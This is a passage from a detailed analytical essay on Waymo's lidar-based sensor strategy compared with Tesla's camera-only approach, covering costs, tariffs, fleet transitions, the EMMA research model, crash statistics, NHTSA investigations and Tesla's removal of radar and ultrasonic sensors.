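Waymo has given only relative costs. It said in 2020 that the fifth generation's sensors cost half as much as the fourth's, and in 2024 that the sixth generation was significantly cheaper still. It attributes part of the latest saving to the wider market, where carmakers now put affordable lidar in ordinary cars.

The dollar figures are rough and come from outside Waymo. Axios cites an estimate of $38,000 for the bare Ojai, or about $78,000 after tariffs, plus roughly $20,000 for self-driving equipment. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) gives the same vehicle price but puts the equipment at about $25,000 before installation. Carscoops reports a higher tariff of 127.5 per cent, which would bring the bare van to about $86,000. On these figures, a finished Ojai would cost between $98,000 and $111,000, excluding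 installation. 凤凰网's *关税高达127.5%也划算！谷歌Waymo自动驾驶公司已买3200辆中国汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the I-PACE robotaxi above $200,000.

On any of these estimates, the tariff costs Waymo more than the sensors and computers do. Miller put the equipment on a 2019 Waymo at over $100,000, so the price may have fallen by three quarters or more.

### How a fleet owner changes sensors

A robotaxi operator can bring in new sensors gradually, and Waymo did so in roughly these steps:

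1. It tested the new hardware while the old cars earned the money. When Waymo announced the sixth generation, its test vehicles had already driven thousands of miles on real roads. Engadget's *Waymo's sixth-generation autonomous fleet has fewer sensors 'without compromising safety'* noted at the time that the new vehicles would work alongside the I-PACEs.
2. It sent the new vehicles out with no driver but only its own people on board. Employees and their guests began taking driverless trips in the Ojai months before the public did.
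3. It let in a few outsiders. On 28 May 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) reports, Waymo said it would offer the Ojai to selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The first rides were free, and Waymo collected the riders' comments.
4. It opened the new vehicles to everyone in those three cities on 19 August, the date of Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* counted about 300 Ojais in the commercial fleet at that point.
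5. It gave some new cities only the new vehicles. Denver and San Diego opened with Ojais alone, while Tampa got I-PACEs.
6. It lets the old cars fade out. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 102 Ojais and 98 I-PACEs at one depot, the first time he had seen the Ojais in the majority there.

Waymo had handled the previous change similarly. In March 2020, Lidar News' *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reported that residents of the Phoenix suburbs, who were used to Waymo's vans, could expect to see I-PACEs on their streets before the cars carried riders.

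This arrangement nearly eliminates several of the switching costs listed earlier. Riders pay only for trips, so Waymo owes nobody a retrofit. If the Ojai had driven badly at first, Waymo could have kept sending I-PACEs, and passengers would barely have noticed. A carmaker that puts an immature system into every new car doesn't have that fallback.

Because Waymo owns its cars, it has to pay for each whole vehicle up front. While two generations are in service, it also needs two sets of spare parts and presumably has to check each software update on both. But it can decide when to retire the older cars. Waymo has already paid for its I-PACEs, so it should keep each one for as long as running it costs less than buying and running an Ojai to do the same work. Replacing the fleet this way spreads the expense of switching over time.

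### What Waymo had to do again

Waymo still took about a year and a half to get from the announcement to driverless operation in early 2026, and two years passed before anyone in the first three cities could ride. In 2024, Waymo had predicted that it would reach driverless operation "in about half the time", presumably compared with the fifth generation.

Engineers had to record new data and retrain the software on it, because a 17-megapixel camera in a new position produces different images from the old ones and the new lidars return different patterns of points. Then they had to validate the whole system. Waymo validates individual components first and then complete vehicles, using closed courses, simulation and public roads. It puts its driving system through a formal safety review before deployment.

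Waymo said in 2024 that what it had learned from earlier hardware "drastically reduces the miles needed" to train and validate the models for the new generation. The company gave no figure and had an interest in making the change sound easy, but the claim is plausible. The software can learn something about cyclists from a recording of one swerving around an open car door, whichever camera took it. The parts of the software that identify objects in raw sensor data probably need more new data than the parts that predict what those objects will do next.

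Waymo also kept the same three kinds of sensor, so its old recordings contained an equivalent for everything the new suite measures. A company that adds lidar for the first time has no old lidar recordings. Removing lidar is easier in this respect because the company already has camera images, paired with lidar distances that can serve as training labels.

### The vehicles underneath

Waymo's tightest constraint now seems to be its supply of vehicles. In 2020 CleanTechnica reported a deal for 20,000 I-PACEs. Jaguar has since stopped making the car, and in September 2026 Waymo's entire fleet, including Ojais, was only slightly more than 4,000 vehicles. Further growth depends on the Ojai, and the US government may cut off its supply.

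The US Commerce Department already restricts Chinese software and hardware in connected vehicles, which are cars that exchange data with the outside world. According to AutoTechInsight's *Ford, other OEMs seek licenses to sell China-built models in US*, the software limits apply from model year 2027 and the hardware limits from model year 2030. Revell (2026), in *Polestar banned from US market under rule targeting China-linked connected vehicles*, reports that Polestar, an electric-car brand also linked to Geely, must stop selling in the United States from the 2027 model year. Waymo maintains that it complies, because Zeekr supplies only the basic vehicle and Waymo installs its own driving and communications systems in Arizona.

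A bill now before Congress would make that argument useless, because it targets where the vehicle comes from. Its sponsors in both chambers announced on 3 December 2026 that they had agreed on a text, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). Webindia123's *US lawmakers reach bipartisan deal to block Chinese vehicles, technology* (2026) describes a ban on import, manufacture and sale, so operating its vans instead of selling them would not help Waymo. The limits on vehicles and software would begin in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible*. The bill is not yet law, and a summary from Senator Moreno's office, *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), mentions waivers.

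Waymo can reduce the impact in two ways. It has been stockpiling Zeekr vehicles, and Axios cites an estimate that it will have imported 5,000 by the end of 2026, more than its whole September fleet. It could also switch to the IONIQ 5, which Hyundai builds in Georgia, though Waymo was still testing that car in September. Waymo designed its sixth-generation hardware to fit both vehicles. The fifth generation was also adaptable. Waymo (2020) describes hardware that engineers could mount in several places on a vehicle, and sensors that designers treated as separate from the car. Moving to the IONIQ 5 would still change the height and angle of the sensors, so Waymo would have to repeat some of the testing.

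Lidar didn't cause this dependence. Waymo says the core components of its lidar are designed and built in California. If the bill passes, Waymo will lose a van but can keep the sensors.

### High-definition maps

Before it starts service in a new area, Waymo maps the lane markers, signs, kerbs and crosswalks in great detail. Its cars then match what their sensors detect against the map to work out exactly where they are. Relying on such a map could lock a company in, because every new city requires more mapping and software that has always had a map may drive badly without one.

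Waymo's own descriptions don't make clear how much its cars depend on the maps. In its general account of the technology, Waymo says the cars use maps to find their exact position "at all times". Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, gives the map a more modest role as a "prior", a starting expectation that the car combines with its sensor data and can override when it meets a detour, for example. The same post describes an AI system that keeps the maps up to date. Both accounts could be true, since a car can rely on a map for its position without relying on it for current roadworks. Waymo hasn't published the best test of this dependence, which would be to drive the same streets with the map switched off.

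The cost of mapping, at least, does not seem to be holding Waymo back much. In late October 2026 it announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles of territory in five cities within about a week, though the mapping itself must have taken longer.

Maps may even make lidar easier to give up. The camera detector described earlier placed objects more accurately when it had a stored three-dimensional map of the street, which gave it some of the geometry that lidar would otherwise supply. A company with good maps could in principle keep lidar on a few mapping cars and remove it from the taxis. That would make the company more dependent on its maps, a different kind of lock-in from the one Musk described. The taxis would also have to detect anything not on the map, such as a child who has just stepped off the kerb, without lidar.

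### A safety case that assumes lidar

A safety case is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use. Waymo's safety case assumes that its cars have three kinds of sensor that back each other up. Its safety record, which by its own analysis is 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, also comes from cars with all three. If Waymo removed lidar, much of that record would no longer be evidence that its cars are safe.

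A hypothetical example shows how long it could take to test a sensor change. Suppose Waymo wanted to be 95 per cent confident that a camera-only car has a certain kind of serious crash less than once in 10 million miles. It would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a crash. A hundred test cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would take nearly six years. Four thousand cars could do it in under two months, but Waymo would have to take lidar off its whole fleet before it knew whether that was safe.

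Waymo could begin more cheaply by running camera-only software in the background on its present cars while the full system drives, and looking for moments when the cameras missed something that the lidar caught. Only a company with lidar on its cars can make that comparison at scale. It wouldn't replace real driving, because the camera-only software wouldn't control the car and so the test couldn't show what its decisions would lead to, but it could rule out a bad system quickly. The safety case would still make dropping lidar slow, but having lidar would make it easier for Waymo to find out whether dropping it was a good idea.

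### EMMA, a driving model that uses only cameras

Waymo's researchers have also built a model that drives from cameras alone, without lidar, radar or a high-definition map. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, which accepts both text and images. The model receives images from cameras around the car, a route instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written as text. It outputs the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds, also as text. The basic version can be trained using only recordings of where a car went.

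On an internal Waymo test of five-second plans, EMMA was off by 0.68 metres, while MotionLM, an older Waymo model trained on the same dataset, was off by 0.70 metres. MotionLM worked from object positions that other software had found and road maps that people had made by hand, both of which relied heavily on lidar data. When the researchers first trained EMMA on 24 million more driving scenes and had it reason in words before answering, its error fell to 0.54 metres, and it was still improving when they ran out of data.

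These tests overstate how close cameras are to being sufficient. They measure how well a model predicts what a recorded car did next, and ordinary driving is easy to predict. On nuScenes, EMMA's average error over three seconds was 0.32 metres without the extra training, but a simple model that ignores the cameras and extrapolates from the car's own motion had an error of 0.35 metres. Hwang and colleagues warn that many of those scenes can be solved this way. EMMA also did well at detecting objects, but only compared with other camera-based systems and under a scoring rule that tolerates errors in distance, which lidar measures better than cameras.

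Hwang and colleagues are frank about other limits too:

- EMMA looks at no more than four frames at a time, so it has little memory of what happened a few seconds ago.
- It can't take in lidar or radar data, which limits its grasp of three-dimensional space.
- It can explain its decisions, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the driving.
- Testing it properly requires realistic simulated camera images, which take a lot of computing.
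- It is slow. A faster version produces three plans a second, and a car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 10 metres between one plan and the next.

Hwang and colleagues left out lidar because general-purpose models like Gemini learn from huge collections of text and images, and no comparable collection of lidar data exists. They would like to add lidar once someone has trained a large enough model to process it, so the omission was not a step towards removing it from Waymo's cars. This shortage of data gives Musk's argument some support that he didn't offer in 2018. Camera-based systems now benefit from progress in general AI with almost no extra work, while a company that relies on lidar has to do more of the work itself.

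By August 2026 Waymo was using vision-language models, the family EMMA belongs to, to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. Their output informs the main system, where faster software combines data from all the sensors and controls the car. A separate safety layer checks every planned path. EMMA therefore keeps a camera-based approach open as research, but Waymo could not switch to it next year.

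### Unable to drop lidar, or unwilling

Waymo plainly doesn't want to drop lidar currently. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard engineering, told Mathews that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net", and he showed videos in which lidar detected people about to step into the road before the cameras did. Waymo picked those videos, so we can't infer from them how often lidar detects people first. Asked about rival systems, he said that if someone matched Waymo's safety at its scale with a different system, "We'll take that."

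Statements alone are weak evidence, but the incentives support them. If lidar accounts for $8,000 of the equipment on an Ojai, and the van gives 20 rides a day for five years, removing the lidar would save about 22 cents a ride. For a carmaker that sells a million cars a year, the same $8,000 a car would come to $8 billion a year. A robotaxi company can keep lidar simply because it reduces risk for little money per ride. If that is why Waymo keeps it, Waymo is not locked in by the definition used here, since it would choose lidar again if it started over.

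There is less evidence on whether Waymo could drop lidar if it wanted to. It has strong cameras, a great many images with matching lidar distances, and researchers who can build a respectable camera-only model. But it has no driverless service that runs without lidar, and it would have to rebuild much of its safety evidence. The switch looks expensive and likely to take years, but Waymo looks far from locked in. The question will stay open until a camera-only rival matches Waymo's safety on a similar scale. If Waymo then wanted to drop lidar and could not, Musk would have been right about the company.

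## Waymo's argument that camera-only safety levels off

Waymo's leaders believe the camera-only companies are the ones that will get stuck. At the start-up investor Y Combinator's Startup School event in August 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, conceded that because humans drive with just their eyes, cameras are a reasonable choice for a company that wants to roughly match human driving or build an assistance product. But if the goal is a driverless car far safer than a human, he said, "weak sensing" gives "a safety curve that flattens out way too early", as transcribed in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026).

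In its list of ten lessons from the same month, Waymo also says that cameras are not enough and that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit".

### Sensors and supervision are separate issues

The claim about sensors and the false-summit claim are separate, though Tesla is the obvious target of both. The claim about sensors would also apply to a company that built a camera-only taxi from scratch and never sold driver assistance, while the false-summit claim would apply to a carmaker that began with driver assistance, even if its cars had lidar.

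Waymo's reason for the false-summit claim is that supervision hides failures. A driver who brakes early may prevent a crash, but the engineers never find out what the car would have done. Waymo says driving with nobody in the car reveals situations that humans or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". This is plausible, but Waymo itself kept people behind the wheel for years before going driverless, so supervised driving can't be useless preparation. A more important difference is that a driverless car has to handle the difficult situations that an assistance system can hand to its driver.

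Neither claim shows that Tesla is locked in. Dolgov's claim is about how safe camera-only driving can get, and a company that reached that limit could still add lidar. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports his view that sensor prices fall so fast that today's price has "a fairly short shelf life". If so, a camera-only company that later adds lidar will benefit from the lower prices too, and the other switching costs are more likely than the price of the hardware to hold it back.

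### What levelling off would look like

Dolgov described reliability as a ladder of nines (90 per cent, 99 per cent, 99.9 per cent and so on), with each step taking about ten times as much effort as the last. He thinks the mistake is to pick the technology that improves fastest at first and assume it will keep improving at that rate, when it may level off below what the product needs. Karpathy had said much the same about lidar in 2019. Dolgov's argument is a good reason to distrust early progress, but it applies to every technology and doesn't show whether cameras will level off first.

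A simple model with invented figures shows how a limit on sensing would appear in crash rates. In it, a car has some serious crashes because it fails to detect something, and others because it detects everything but makes a bad decision. Better software halves the number of bad-decision crashes every year but doesn't reduce the number of crashes from missed objects, which stays at 0.05 per million miles for a camera-only car and 0.005 for a car that also has lidar and radar.

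| Year | Bad decisions, either car | Camera-only car, total | Car with all three sensors, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.805 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.018 |

At the start, the camera-only car crashes about 6 per cent more often than the other car, a difference that would be very hard to measure on the road. After six years it crashes about three and a half times as often. Rapid improvement in FSD now would therefore not be evidence against Dolgov. A poor crash rate now isn't evidence for him either, because a system has reached its ceiling when it stops improving, and one bad year can't show that. Electrek nevertheless treats Tesla's early robotaxi results as a sign of the ceiling he described.

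Even in year six, the camera-only car in this example has 70 per cent fewer serious crashes than the human drivers in Waymo's cities, who have about 0.21 per million miles. Some regulators and passengers would be happy with that. Dolgov's argument depends on a stricter standard, which is why he specified "strongly superhuman" performance.

### What Waymo found when it removed sensors

Camera-only safety has a ceiling only if cameras sometimes fail to record something important, software cannot make up for it, and lidar or radar detects what the cameras missed. This must also happen often enough, in dangerous enough situations, to keep the crash rate above the level the product needs.

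Cameras sometimes fail for reasons besides darkness and glare. Dolgov described a Waymo car that picked up a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove and used its other sensors to get back to the depot.

It is less clear whether software can compensate. "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. That is true of a single image, because no software can find a pedestrian who doesn't show up in the pixels. But software can also use what the car detected a second earlier, check a map, or slow the car down, which is mostly what a careful human driver does in fog.

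Thirumalai also described the closest evidence to a direct test. When Waymo trained its models, it found that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more of them removed. Neither Axios nor Waymo's list of lessons gives figures. To judge the result, we would need to know how many objects the reduced systems missed, at what distance, and how many of those misses would have caused a crash.

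We would also need to know how much work went into the camera-only version. If Waymo just removed sensors from software designed for all three, its test would make cameras look worse than they are, as in the earlier example of fusion software running without lidar. Waymo trained the models itself, so it may have avoided this problem.

In its list of lessons, Waymo says that after more than 200 million miles "the data is clear" that safe driverless operation at scale takes more than cameras. Waymo's cars, however, drove those miles with cameras, lidar and radar, so the data can show that the combination works but not that it is necessary.

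#### The dust storm

Dolgov's most striking example came from a dust storm in Phoenix, where the camera image showed almost nothing but the lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. He also showed people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chasing dogs across an unlit street.

These cases prove that lidar sometimes detects people whom cameras miss, but Waymo hand-picked the cases, like the videos Thirumalai showed. Lidar also doesn't reliably help in dust. Dust blinded both the camera and the lidar on Stanley, the 2005 desert racer, and Waymo credits radar, not lidar, with getting through dust in its list of lessons. Lidar may work in thin dust but not in thick dust.

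A camera-only taxi could also pull over in a dust storm, as a sensible human would, losing some fares but avoiding a crash. The children on the dark street are a better example for Dolgov, because the camera images there show no obvious sign of danger. A human driver might well have hit them too, so the case fits his argument that lidar matters most to a company that wants to do much better than humans.

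### The federal investigation of FSD in poor visibility

Pulling over works only if the car recognises that it can't see well enough. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's cars recognise this.

NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that the investigation covered 2,410,002 vehicles. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which Chakraborty (2026) says is required before the agency can seek a recall. By then the case covered nine crashes, including the fatal one, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists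 six more recent incidents that the agency planned to examine.

The suspected defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software when it began to phase out radar in 2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

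Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led it to under-report such crashes.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency asks how far the cameras can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also demands all material connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. NHTSA doesn't say in the letter what the document concludes, and the title alone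 proves little. 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, still treated the investigation as open on 5 December 2026.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate, and NHTSA hasn't compared them with human crashes in the same conditions. It also hasn't found that lidar or radar would have prevented them. But the crashes weaken the argument that a camera-only car can slow down when it can't see, because the software detected the problem too late or not at all. A supervising driver has a chance to catch such a mistake, while a driverless car's software would have to detect the problem early enough to handle it alone. The investigation is therefore also relevant to the false-summit claim.

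Stopping can also be dangerous. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that two fatal crashes in the US involved Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it isn't known whether poor visibility contributed.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes regular comparisons with human drivers. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives these crash rates per million miles:

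| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require the company to file, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human figures come from police reports on ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police, but they did not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

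The serious-injury result means Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could have affected the percentage, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion. If we take the human rate as given, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 per cent. On Dolgov's ladder, Waymo is about 1.3 nines above human drivers.

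TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an outside study that also found fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for humans, over about 50 million miles. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own analysis found 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there.

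This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but weaker evidence about lidar, because the cars also have detailed maps and a separate layer of safety software. Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 95 per cent would remain without lidar.

### Why Tesla's driverless miles can't settle the matter

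The natural comparison would be with Tesla's robotaxis, which use only cameras. Tesla launched the service in Austin in 2025. In August 2026, Electrek reported a confirmed total of 380,000 driverless miles, a distance Waymo's cars now cover in less than a day.

At the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, we would expect 0.08 such crashes in 380,000 miles. The chance of having none at all would be:

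- 92 per cent for a car as safe as a human driver
- 79 per cent for a car three times as dangerous as a human driver
- more than 99 per cent for a car as safe as Waymo's

A clean record is likely in all three cases, so it would be almost no help in working out which kind of car Tesla has. Tesla would need about 14 million driverless miles without a serious crash to be 95 per cent confident of beating the human rate, and about 270 million to be equally confident of beating Waymo's. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that NHTSA put the robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. If each drove 100 miles a day with nobody supervising, the fleet would take about five months to reach 14 million miles and more than seven years to reach 270 million.

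Less serious crashes are more common, so they give an earlier indication of safety. Human drivers would have about 1.4 injury crashes in 380,000 miles. A car three times as dangerous would have about 4.3, and would be very unlikely to have none. A small number of miles can therefore reveal that a system is bad, though it can't prove that one is excellent.

Electrek reports that Tesla's robotaxi data show a crash rate about three times worse than that of human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the front seat. But robotaxi companies have to report minor contact that human drivers often don't report. NHTSA estimates that 60 per cent of property-damage crashes are never reported to the police. A comparison that doesn't correct for this makes robotaxis look worse than they are, and Electrek doesn't explain whether its figure includes such a correction.

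Tesla has far more miles with supervised FSD, but a crash rate from those miles measures the software and an attentive human together. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of promoting FSD with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics". Even complete and accurate statistics on supervised driving wouldn't show how the software performs alone, which is why Waymo calls this route a false summit.

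### Failures that lidar may not prevent

Waymo's recent trouble involved cars with all three kinds of sensor. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets.

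A Waymo car that tries to get around a line of patrol cars has probably detected them, but it seems not to have recognized that they meant "stop here". Measuring their distance more precisely would not have helped. The cause could be something else, such as an outdated map, but it is hard to think of one that another lidar would fix.

These incidents don't appear in Waymo's safety record, because nobody was hurt and the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. They give some support to Musk's view that recognition is the hard part of driving. In the model above, they count as bad decisions, which every company has to reduce whatever sensors it uses.

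Tesla has similar problems. NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road while using FSD, covering 58 incidents, 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Lidar would not have helped with the red lights. The petition Lambert describes accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones, which also has more to do with following the rules of the road than with detecting objects.

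If most of the remaining crashes are of this kind, a company that uses only cameras could keep making its cars safer for years before its sensors became the main limit. Camera-only safety could therefore level off, as Dolgov argues, but later than he expects.

### Tesla's best reply

Tesla could accept everything Dolgov said about dust storms and still dispute his standard, because a cheaper system with a lower safety ceiling could do more good if more people had it. If 3.2 million privately owned Teslas each drove 10,000 miles a year, they would have about 6,700 serious crashes at the human rate. Camera-only software that halved that number would prevent more than 3,300 crashes a year. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would have about 42 serious crashes at the human rate, so even a 95 per cent reduction would prevent only about 40.

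Tesla has not yet shown that its software can halve serious crashes without a human supervising. The argument also weakens as lidar gets cheaper, because a carmaker could then put the better system in just as many cars.

Tesla's data is another part of the reply. In a statement quoted in NHTSA's July letter, Tesla says its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which comes to about 75 billion miles a year. A fleet that size will encounter almost every strange situation many times. This should help Tesla's cars make fewer bad decisions, which are evidently still a problem for Waymo too. The data helps less when the cameras record nothing useful, though Tesla could still use footage from the moments before to train its cars to slow down earlier.

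Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The capability presumably uses the sensor's raw light readings, which may preserve detail that ordinary image processing throws away. This could work in glare as long as the sensor isn't completely saturated, but it would do little in thick dust, where hardly any light from a pedestrian reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results and for a list of the cars that have the feature.

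Musk objects to extra sensors because they can disagree, and he considers that confusion more dangerous than relying on one kind, according to 试驾备忘录. The risk is real in detectors that tightly blend data from different sensors, as Zhao, Zheng and Li warned. But Waymo's cars combine three kinds of sensor and have a very low rate of serious crashes, so the problem is evidently manageable.

Both companies have a large financial stake in the answer. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt also favour the company with the longest record of driverless miles. Tesla has sold millions of cars without lidar, many to people who expect the cars to drive themselves one day, including owners of older models with its Hardware 3 computer. Those owners would have a stronger claim against Tesla if it conceded that cameras are not enough. Waymo could make its case much stronger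 by publishing what happened when it removed the sensors, as could Tesla by publishing its driverless mileage every month, along with full descriptions of its crashes.

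## Tesla removes radar and ultrasonic sensors, 2021 to 2023

According to Electrek's *Tesla announces it's moving away from ultrasonic sensors* (2022), Tesla's cars used to have eight cameras, a forward radar and a ring of ultrasonic sensors, which Tesla claimed would eventually be enough for full self-driving. Tesla then dropped the radar and ultrasonic sensors, which shows that a carmaker with a very large fleet can change its sensor suite, at least by removing sensors.

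Tesla calls its camera-only system Tesla Vision. On its support page for the system, Tesla gives this order:

- 2021: the Model 3 and Model Y lose their radar.
- 2022: the Model S and Model X lose theirs.
- October 2022: Tesla starts to drop ultrasonic sensors from the Model 3 and Model Y.
- 2023: the Model S and Model X are due to follow.

Tesla removed radar on different dates in different markets. In North America, the Model 3 and Model Y came without it from May 2021, and the Model S and Model X from mid-February 2022, according to Nedelea (2022), in *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X*. Tesla said it started with its best-selling models because they would quickly supply a lot of real-world data. That helped it improve the software sooner, but also gave more customers the unfinished version.

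### What stopped working, and for how long

Tesla warned buyers in May 2021 that some features would be limited at first, Electrek reported. Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, would work only up to 75 mph and follow the car ahead at a longer distance. Smart Summon, which drives the car across a car park to its owner, and Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance might be off at delivery. Tesla dropped the ultrasonic sensors the next year, which took away most of the parking features.

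| Feature | At first | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Summon and lane-departure avoidance (radar) | Possibly off, May 2021 | Around the end of June 2021 |
| Autosteer's top speed (radar) | 75 mph, down from 90 | 80 mph around the end of June 2021, 85 mph in May 2022 |
| Shortest following distance (radar) | Longer than before | Still longer in 2023 |
| Park Assist, which warns of nearby objects (ultrasonic) | Missing, October 2022 | About six months later |
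| Autopark, which steers into a parking space (ultrasonic) | Missing, October 2022 | North America first, Europe in 2024 |
| Summon and Smart Summon (ultrasonic) | Missing, October 2022 | Still missing when Autopark returned |

The losses from removing radar were mostly brief. PiunikaWeb (2021) still listed Smart Summon and lane-departure avoidance as disabled on 29 June, but Teslarati's *Tesla restores Autopilot features for pure vision Model 3 and Model Y* describes an update at about that time that restored both. Musk said the 75 mph limit had been a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. Tesla North's *Tesla Vision Autopilot Gets Increased Maximum Speed to 85 mph* (2022) reports a later increase to 85 mph for camera-only cars, still 5 mph below Electrek's figure for cars with radar.

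Parking features took much longer to return, although Tesla had told buyers to expect "a short period of time". Armstrong's *Tesla Introduces Vision Park Assist* dates the return of Park Assist to about six months after Tesla removed the sensors. European owners waited until a 2024 update for Autopark, according to autoevolution's *Tesla Launches Vision-Based Autopark Outside North America for the First Time*. TechRadar's *Tesla finally rolls out new Autopark feature* notes that Summon was still missing when Autopark came back. Tesla had replaced the ultrasonic readings with an "occupancy network", software that uses camera images to estimate which parts of the space around the car are occupied. Parking is hard for this software, presumably because a few centimetres matter and the cameras can't see everything close to the bumpers.

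Tesla deliberately accepted worse performance when it removed the sensors, a downhill step in hill-climbing terms, and parking performance took more than a year to recover. Much of the burden fell on Tesla's customers, who drove cars with missing features.

### How regulators and Consumer Reports reacted

NHTSA removed its check marks for four safety features from Model 3s and Model Ys built on or after 27 April 2021: forward collision warning, lane departure warning and two forms of automatic emergency braking (Claims Journal, *Consumer Reports Drops ‘Top Pick’ Rating for Tesla Model 3*, 2021). Consumer Reports then withdrew its "Top Pick" status from the cars without radar. *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models* (Krisher, 2021) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund to test cars, also withdrew its highest award.

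A car without a check mark could still have the feature. Electrek reported that NHTSA said it gave the marks only to the production range it had tested. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award* adds that NHTSA also accepted a manufacturer's own report that a car met its criteria. For a few weeks, buyers had no independent evidence that their new cars would brake in an emergency. Consumer Reports asked Tesla whether it had delivered any cars without working collision warning or emergency braking, and Tesla did not answer.

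The IIHS then tested a camera-only Model 3 and gave it the same ratings as the radar version, the highest for avoiding other vehicles and the second highest for avoiding pedestrians. Consumer Reports restored the car's status, although the car's overall score had dropped from 78 to 75 in the meantime.

The camera-only car now has a better pedestrian rating than the radar car. In one test in IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model 3*, a child-sized dummy crosses in front of a car travelling at 25 mph. The camera-only car avoided the dummy, while the radar car slowed by only 5 mph before hitting it. Better software is a more likely explanation than the removal of radar, because the camera-only car's rating rose after the first tests while it still had no radar. The IIHS ran these pedestrian tests in daylight, so they are weak evidence of how the cars perform in fog or darkness, where radar should help most.

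### Cars whose radar still worked

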